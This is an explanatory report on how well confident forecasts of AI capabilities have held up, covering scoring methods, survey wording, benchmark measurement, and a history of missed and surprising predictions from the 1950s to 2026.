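# How reliable are confident predictions that a missing AI capability will arrive with more time or scale?

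## What the prediction claims and how to make it checkable

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern a capability gap, meaning something people can do that AI systems cannot yet do to a stated standard. Some people predict that such a gap will close with more years or more computing power, and they usually call the capability "only a matter of time". Others are equally confident that machines will never manage it. Investors, governments and research funders act on both kinds of forecast. Both are hard to check because forecasters usually don't specify what would count as the capability arriving, or when it would arrive.

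### Four claims in one sentence

Five researchers answered the title question of The Conversation's *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?* (2023), and all five said yes. One of them, whom ScienceAlert identifies in its copy of the article as Seyedali Mirjalili, a specialist in AI and swarm intelligence, wrote: "It is just a matter of time." Anyone who says this may be making up to four claims:

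1. The capability is possible for a machine.
2. The present approach is enough to reach it.
3. It will come by a certain date.
4. The speaker is this sure.

Mirjalili called more general AI "a certainty of the future" but gave no date. Mirjalili also wrote that intuition, empathy and creativity were still beyond AI and that "breakthroughs in algorithms" would supply them. The claim that their arrival is "a matter of time" therefore assumes new algorithms, not just more of the present approach.

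The argument behind the certainty was historical. Many people once believed that only humans could play computer games, recognise images or create content, and they were wrong. This is decent evidence that further capabilities are possible, but poor evidence for when they will arrive, because a list of past successes leaves out whatever people expected and did not get.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar leap in a June 2025 speech. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes him as saying "The brain is a biological computer" and asking why a digital one should not do the same things. From this, he predicted that AI will one day do everything people can do. But if the brain argument is sound now, it was sound in 1950, so it gives no reason to expect the capability in one decade rather than another. Another of the five researchers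 in The Conversation also took human beings as proof that physics allows flexible intelligence, but did not use that argument to set a date. This researcher called the timeline highly uncertain, expected the path to need unpredictable breakthroughs, and relied on a survey of experts for a date.

Forecasts from late 2026 tend to have dates, but evidence for one claim is still used to support another. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel extrapolates from fast progress in fields where a machine can check the answers to AI research, and from AI research to everything else. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts much of the first part of this argument. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at engineering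 large computing systems within a few years, but doubts that this will change the nature of the models. The two writers disagree about what fast progress will lead to, and another month of it in mathematics would do little to settle that.

### What "more scale" means

Scale can mean the amount of computing power or data used to build or run an AI system, or the size of its model.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next fragment of a huge amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The model learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry because they help it predict the text, without anyone writing them in. In reasoning training, which comes later, the model works through problems step by step, a checker such as an answer key or a program test marks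 the result, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning. It is easiest where answers can be checked, which is one reason results from mathematics may not carry over to fields without an answer key.

Developers can also add computing power while the model is working on a question (test-time compute). In an extreme case in September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which were copies of the model that could run code, read stored web pages and message each other. According to company figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took 88 hours from launch to solution and produced about 130 billion output tokens (fragments of text) on that problem alone.

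Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer buys four times as much computing power, and a better training method reaches the same error with half the computation, effective compute rises eightfold. The measure is useful, but it makes "more scale" ambiguous, because part of that rise came from a new idea. Methods that do the same training with less computation count toward effective compute, but a missing idea does not. A missing idea is a method or theory that nobody has yet, and without it, more of the present approach will not close the gap. Saying that a capability will "come with scale" therefore implies that no idea is missing.

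### Two ways to be wrong

Forecasters can be wrong by predicting a capability that never arrives or by predicting a limit that does not exist. People have made both kinds of prediction about humanoid robots. *The question is really just how long it will take* (O'Brien, 2025) takes its title from the words of Modar Alaoui, a venture capitalist who founded a summit for makers of such robots. The article also quotes Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, who wrote that "today's humanoid robots will not learn how to be dexterous" despite the billions that investors might spend on training them.

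Neither statement has a date, and adding one would make both testable. Without a date, no event can refute Alaoui's prediction, because the robots could always arrive later. A single dexterous robot could refute Brooks's prediction, though its defenders could always reply that the robot was not one of "today's". Brooks's prediction also could not be proved right, however many clumsy robots were built.

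### Writing the claim so that it can fail

The first step in judging a prediction is to rewrite it with a task, a standard, a date, a judge and a probability. Some forecasters get most of the way unprompted. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a forecast by the researcher Ege Erdil for 2027: AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That has a task, a date and part of a standard. "Simple", "roughly" and "can" still need work, and nobody has the job of deciding. A version that someone could score might read:

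> By 31 December 2027, an autonomous robot will fold a basket of 20 mixed garments that it has not handled before, in no more than 1.25 times the median time five adults take to fold the same basket. At least 18 garments must pass a neatness check fixed in advance. The robot must do this for at least nine of ten consecutive baskets. A university laboratory with no stake in the manufacturer will run the test and publish unedited video. This outcome has a 60% probability.

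The 60% is only an illustration. The forecaster should also decide how to score the forecast if no laboratory runs the test. Counting that as a failure would make the forecast depend partly on whether laboratories are interested, so it may be better to void the question.

Once the date has passed, the Brier score grades the forecast. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome set at 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

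Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Raising a forecast from 60% to 95% improves the score by about 0.16 if the robot succeeds and worsens it by about 0.54 if the robot fails. Someone who says 95% on every question has to be right more than 72.5% of the time to beat a forecaster who always says 50%. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For someone who believes 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while reporting 95% gives 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.36, which is worse. The penalty for being wrong is the same for confident sceptics and confident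 enthusiasts, since a 5% forecast for something that happens scores 0.9025, as does a 95% forecast for something that doesn't.

The result of a single forecast proves little, since 95% forecasts should fail one time in twenty. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, can only be measured over many forecasts. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that experts have no track record on the arrival of human-level AI, and that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

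### How wording changes the verdict

The Navier–Stokes result is a good test of wording because several groups had already written questions it might settle. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a recurring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The September proof easily meets that wording.

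Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has stricter criteria. Forecasters had to predict when an AI system "operating independently" would solve one of the problems, with the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and launched the agents after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been resolved. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. A judge would have to decide whether all this counts as operating independently, and even if it does, the proof must still appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

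The rules of Solflare's betting market *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* do not depend on AI. They require the Clay Institute to announce an award, and they normally don't count a "counterexample or disproof". OpenAI's model proved that the equations can break down. The official statement of the prize problem accepts such a proof, but a trader could argue that the market's rule excludes it. Depending on the rules used, the same proof therefore counts as a success, as not yet a success, or possibly as a failure.

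Careful wording also gets lost when predictions are summarised. In their summary of the expert panel's answers, Sarma and colleagues refer to the likelihood of AI "solving" a prize problem and leave out the words about assistance. They also describe a much larger effect of wording in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, was 69 years later, in 2116.

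It matters just as much whether a prediction is judged by the system's best attempt or by all its attempts. For example, if a robot folds 80% of baskets successfully and each attempt is independent, it is almost certain to fold at least one basket out of ten. Its chance of folding at least nine is about 38%, and of folding all ten about 11%. A company could film one success and announce that robots can now fold laundry, but a customer with ten baskets would disagree after using the same robot.

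A capability can also be demonstrated years before it is in daily use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system with the capability exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or society. They note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. O'Brien describes a museum exhibit of Google's 2014 self-driving prototype, near streets where Google's affiliate Waymo was carrying passengers eleven years later. Even that is a middle stage, since according to a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Waymo's technology basically works but it will take years more before most taxis are driverless. The laundry forecast above concerns only the first stage. A forecast about laundries buying the robots would need a different test and probably a later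 date.

### When a benchmark is the judge

Many forecasters avoid arguments of this kind by naming a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. This is sensible, but benchmarks change between versions, and scores depend on how the test is run. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and ended up auditing the public evidence such a forecast would need, covering 62 systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. Costa treats a score as the joint product of the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompts and tools testers give the model, the computing budget, the grader and the date, so a score can change while the model stays the same. In one study Costa cites, the same set of answers got different marks when a different language model graded it.

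The clearest example of a version change is the evaluation organisation METR's revision of its time-horizon measure from version 1.0 to 1.1. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Costa compared seven systems that had results on both versions, using a logarithmic scale on which a slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same factor. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, and a trend that doubled every six months would appear to double every five. The estimate is uncertain, and the true slope may be close to 1. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems. However, joining old and new scores into one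 trend line assumes that the slope is exactly 1.

Gaps in the record matter more for claims about scale. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon at 50% success. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the weights, 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights has a METR horizon. An outsider who predicts that more training compute will let AI complete longer tasks therefore has very few data points from which to estimate a trend. Most of the evidence also comes from one source, METR, which produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements.

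Costa picked the systems by hand, so these proportions describe the sample and not the whole field, and developers presumably hold much fuller records in private. Nor does Costa conclude that forecasting is hopeless. The audit ends with six things that a dated forecast should report:

- the exact target and the population it covers
- the benchmark version, and how it links to earlier ones
- the model, tools, grader and computing budget
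- the observations that connect the predictor to the outcome
- how far the sources depend on one another
- a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the method on past data

Few public predictions would pass. For everyday purposes, most of the benefit comes from the second and third items, along with a rule for what happens if the benchmark's owners change it before the deadline.

### A survey question that went wrong

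Even forecasting specialists can misreport what they asked. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard noticed that the panellists had answered a different question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) quotes the wording, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, and reading it as a probability is like treating a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that the candidate will win.

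The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, calculates how much difference this can make. Suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and that the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it does not. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. If the 90% and 20% are instead the shares of the panel that would pick "rapid", the best prediction of the vote share is again about 36% when answers are scored by squared error, as the organisers did, but 20% when they are scored by absolute error. The same belief about AI can therefore justify an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on how the question is read and scored. Panellists were unlikely to do this arithmetic during a long survey, and one of them, an experienced forecaster, admitted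 to having misread the question.

The institute corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as a predicted share of panellists. It defended asking about the panel's vote because that vote can be checked in 2030, unlike a bare opinion about whether progress was "rapid". It also said that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. Those are fair points, and the fault affects only one of 18 questions, but it means nobody can say with confidence what the 23% measures. titotal suggests asking people directly for the probability of rapid progress, to record what they believe, and then asking separately how the panel will vote, to get a prediction that can be scored.

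## AI promises that came late or not at all

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when AI will gain particular capabilities, and most of the early dates have passed. The best-known early predictions come from a talk by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, in November 1957. He wrote it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They made four forecasts, each with a deadline of ten years.

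| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Not by 1967. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and in September 2026 OpenAI's model produced the far more important Navier–Stokes proof described above |
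| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Nobody named the critics, so the date is a matter of opinion |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | This has not happened |

The chess forecast took 40 years to come true instead of ten. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had a point about the direction of progress, at least for chess and mathematics. But the forecasts had deadlines, and anyone who planned around the 1967 deadline for a chess champion would have waited another 30 years.

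Sceptics also misjudged chess. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admitted that he had expected Kasparov to win easily.

### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's generation

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Simon first published it in 1960, though it is often dated to 1965, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985, depending on the edition. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the original wording of many early forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate this forecast. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

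Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was wrong, even when read in the context of comparative advantage. Comparative advantage concerns how work is best divided between people and machines, and people can keep it even if machines are better at everything, so it doesn't qualify his claim about ability. His economic prediction has held up better, since rough manual work is still hard to automate.

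Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, which puts the deadline in the 1990s. A more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably unreliable. Darrach (1970) quoted him in Life magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor was nearly ready to explore the moon.

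In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970, eight years later, he had publicly pushed his date back by 16 years, guessing that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years.

### What the forecasters were reasoning from

Simon's talk, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints at length, described the evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter O from A. Another, by Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Other computers played checkers fairly well, designed small electric motors and composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few", then predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems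 that people handle.

To get from the examples to the prediction, people assumed, among other things, that chess contained the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered it would be most of the way to mastering everything else. They also assumed that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) finds this second assumption behind the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Computers were already doing calculations that only skilled people could do, and nobody had yet shown that parsing an English sentence was much harder for a computer.

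Armstrong and colleagues therefore think the proposal was reasonable for its time, though overconfident. They point out that the early successes might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had about nine kilobytes of memory (73,728 bits). Anyone who expected intelligence from such machines was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

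Some people saw the problem at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, which could be very difficult to invent. In this report's terms, he suspected a missing idea. A colleague quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed after reading about the program behind the chess forecast, "because I knew too much about chess".

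The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most detailed critique, in 1965. Armstrong et al. and Muehlhauser both find it impressive in hindsight, especially its account of how early successes led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. But Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. He was largely right about those methods, but his broader wording would have ruled out much of what digital computers now do. The librarian Mortimer Taube made a cruder argument in 1961, that translation needs intuition and computers cannot have it, but machine translation is now routine.

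### Whether the optimism was typical

Muehlhauser's review suggests that the extreme optimism was limited to some prominent researchers between 1956 and about 1973. The vast majority of early AI papers gave no date for human-level AI. Some people who heard the optimists were also skeptical. When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel to bet that an existing computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked whether he would live that long.

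The earliest known survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. This is good evidence that most researchers did not share Simon's timetable in 1972. It is weaker evidence about 1957, because by 1972 the field had already had several disappointments, including an official American report in 1966 that found no prospect of useful machine translation.

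After 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. An exception was Japan's ten-year "Fifth Generation" project, announced in 1981. A 1983 review in The New York Review of Books quotes a book jacket promising machines that would "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments". The reviewer expected some remarkable hardware but little of the promised reasoning or judgment, and that was roughly the result when the project ended.

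Muehlhauser also tried to guess what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to them. If he had read for more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't really know this.

### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

A few famous quotations can't show how forecasters do in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.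 He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years".

Predicted dates for human-level AI were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. But 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%) put it 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from those already known to be wrong. They offered the plausible explanation that experts improve when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that feedback.

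Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim about experts in 2014. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column for how each forecaster had reached a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". This seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition, or a non-expert's reliance on experts. The number of predictions with that label was 62, the same as the number of supposed experts.

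Because of the mistake, AI researchers who gave reasons for their dates could count as non-experts, while Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities.

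| Group | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster still appears for every group except "others", though the data are sparse. The claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions no longer holds. This difference doesn't show that the experts are accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future and the study could hardly test them. The experts also disagreed among themselves. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection, the median date among predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

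AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate problem with the comparison to failed predictions. Suppose some people in 1990 predicted AI in ten years and others in thirty. By 2010, only the ten-year forecasts had failed, so any collection of failed forecasts contains too many short ones. If all the forecasts together look just like the failed ones, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones. The resemblance therefore can't show that new forecasters are repeating old mistakes.

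The cluster of predictions that human-level AI is about 20 years away is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, will always estimate a 50% chance that it will arrive within about 20 years. That person could say "twenty years" in 1970 and again in 1990 without being inconsistent. Stating such a date confidently would still be a mistake, because the same estimate implies a 25% chance of waiting more than 40 years.

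The same collection supports Muehlhauser's view of the early optimists. All six of its predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If they were independent draws from the same pool, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁶, about 1.6%. Some of the forecasters knew each other, so the predictions were not really independent, but AI Impacts is probably right that this group was unusually optimistic.

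### Three kinds of lateness

A forecast can miss its date for three different reasons:

- **The skill was missing.** No system could do the task, even in good conditions. Championship chess in 1967 is an example.
- **The skill was unreliable.** A system could usually do the task, but it failed too often for the promised use.
- **The skill existed but was not adopted.** A system did the task well enough, but cost, law, habit or the rest of the job kept people from relying on it.

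Delays with different causes need different remedies. A larger model may supply a missing skill or make an unreliable one dependable, but it won't settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. Self-driving cars were late mainly because they weren't reliable enough, while radiology software was late partly because adoption was slow.

### Self-driving cars

Around 2016, several companies promised driverless cars within about five years. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists the promises below by Carlos Ghosn, Mark Fields and John Zimmer. Tesla and General Motors made similar promises.

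| Who | Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 |
| Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan | Self-driving cars | End of the decade |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
| Mark Fields of Ford, 2016 | Cars without pedals on the streets | 2021 |
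| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 |

None of these predictions came true on time. The companies did have cars that could drive themselves much of the time, which contributed to the error because a good demonstration is weak evidence about rare failures. If a car needs a human to rescue it once every 10,000 miles, a 100-mile demonstration will go smoothly about 99% of the time, but a fleet that drives a million miles a day will need about 100 rescues daily, some of them in fast traffic.

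Each kind of difficult driving situation may be very rare, but there are too many kinds for engineers to list in advance. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally the safe thing to do. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work the following year.

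Proving that self-driving cars are safe also takes a long time. American roads see roughly one death per 80 million miles driven. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. Simulations and data on minor crashes can help, but a company that had just built a working car in 2016 was still years away from that evidence.

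The service eventually arrived in a narrower form. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and by 2026 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Its cars drive only in approved areas, and remote staff can send guidance to a car that gets stuck. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Most taxis still have drivers. This is partly a problem of adoption, because companies have to build fleets, win permission city by city and make the rides profitable.

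### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His forecast about the software has turned out differently from his advice about jobs.

The forecast about software was partly right. American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI programs for radiology, most of them for one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke or measuring a lump in the lung. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a program sorted mammograms by risk, so most needed one radiologist's reading instead of the usual two. This cut readings by 44%, and radiologists detected more cancers in the AI-supported group than in the other group. Reliability is still an obstacle for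 some programs, which do worse at a new hospital because its scanners and patients differ from those in the training data.

The advice about jobs was wrong. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,200 or so training places in diagnostic radiology, and many were struggling to fill vacancies. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which ones to order, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. A doctor usually has to sign the report. Faster reading can also increase demand, because doctors order more scans when results are cheap and quick.

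In 2025, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. The correction is fair, but hospitals could have acted on his original advice to stop training radiologists. An American doctor who began specialist training in 2016 typically finished around 2021, so closing the programmes would have cut the supply of radiologists just as hospitals were running short.

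### Why failed promises are over-represented

Writers collect failed predictions much more eagerly than successful ones, which can make it seem that AI promises nearly always fail. Keenable's list includes only wrong predictions, one from each of 29 people, so it can't be used to calculate a base rate, the share of all such predictions that failed. The list also includes one recent forecast that was too pessimistic. Brooks predicted that by 2020 the press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era, but OpenAI released GPT-3 that year.

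Forecasts that did well get less attention. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found them "surprisingly good", though Kurzweil himself graded them very inaccurately.

Forecasts that AI will arrive early are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others may have no reason to. By comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts estimates that such effects make the median published date too early by less than a decade. People who are optimistic about AI are also more likely to become AI researchers, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates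 that this causes a larger bias, of roughly decades.

Published predictions make the typical researcher look more optimistic than they are, and lists of failed predictions make forecasters look less accurate than they are. To measure the success rate fairly, someone would have to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and then grade all of them.

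## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared since 2016

Since 2016, several groups have collected forecasts about AI and later graded them. Most of the forecasts that came due after 2022 underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. Some of the largest underestimates came from people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. Predictions that AI would quickly take people's jobs, by contrast, have mostly overestimated the pace of job losses.

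### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked leading AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a best-selling novel. About one in five replied, 352 in all. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked each milestone in 2023 against the year by which the researchers had thought it 50% likely. By his count, six milestones came early and six came late, as expected from unbiased forecasts. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. They had been 90% sure that a machine would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but none had. They were exactly right in expecting AI to write a passable high-school history essay in 2023.

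The even split depends partly on how Alexander graded two milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from a video. His table for the 2016 survey counts both as early successes, but his table for a later survey lists both as not yet achieved. Without them, only four milestones came early. He warns that such grading is subjective.

Alexander's own doubts began with how much the answers depended on the wording. The median forecast was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which Grace regarded as much the same question. He suspected that many respondents had no model of AI progress in mind and named a number of years that sounded right for a hard but possible problem. If the event happens six years after a first survey, someone who always answers "six years"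 will look accurate in that survey but badly wrong in a second one taken a few months before the event.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and about 740 respondents, most of them new. By the time Alexander graded it, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than respondents expected and eight outside their 90% ranges. AI had reached some of them before the survey. For example, the poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent expected a program that good in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five of the nine, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

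The 2016 and 2022 surveys allow a rough test of Alexander's suspicion. Between them, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. If researchers had fixed dates in mind, none of the dates would have moved, and if they were just giving the same number of years from the present each time, every date would have moved six years later.

The largest error in the 2016 survey was the researchers' forecast that machines would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points, as described in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The 2016 forecast was therefore about 40 years too late, and the 2022 researchers' forecast of 2037 was 11 years too late. Alexander could not count this error in 2023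 because the milestone was not yet due and no machine had reached it.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) compares that round's main result with those of earlier rounds.

| Survey | Median date for machines that outperform people at every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
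| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date barely moved before ChatGPT and has come 17 years closer since, so researchers do respond to evidence. Their forecasts still depend on how the question is worded, as the 2024 median for automating every occupation was 2098. Only 10% of the researchers invited took part, and the organisers think the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to compile the invitation list.

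### Superforecasters and specialists

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Superforecasters are chosen for their proven record on short-term questions about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

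| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

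On the olympiad, those forecasts earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Progress on the MATH benchmark had already surprised another set of forecasters. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the benchmark, published their forecasts of about 50% accuracy for mid-2025 and 80% for 2028. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024.

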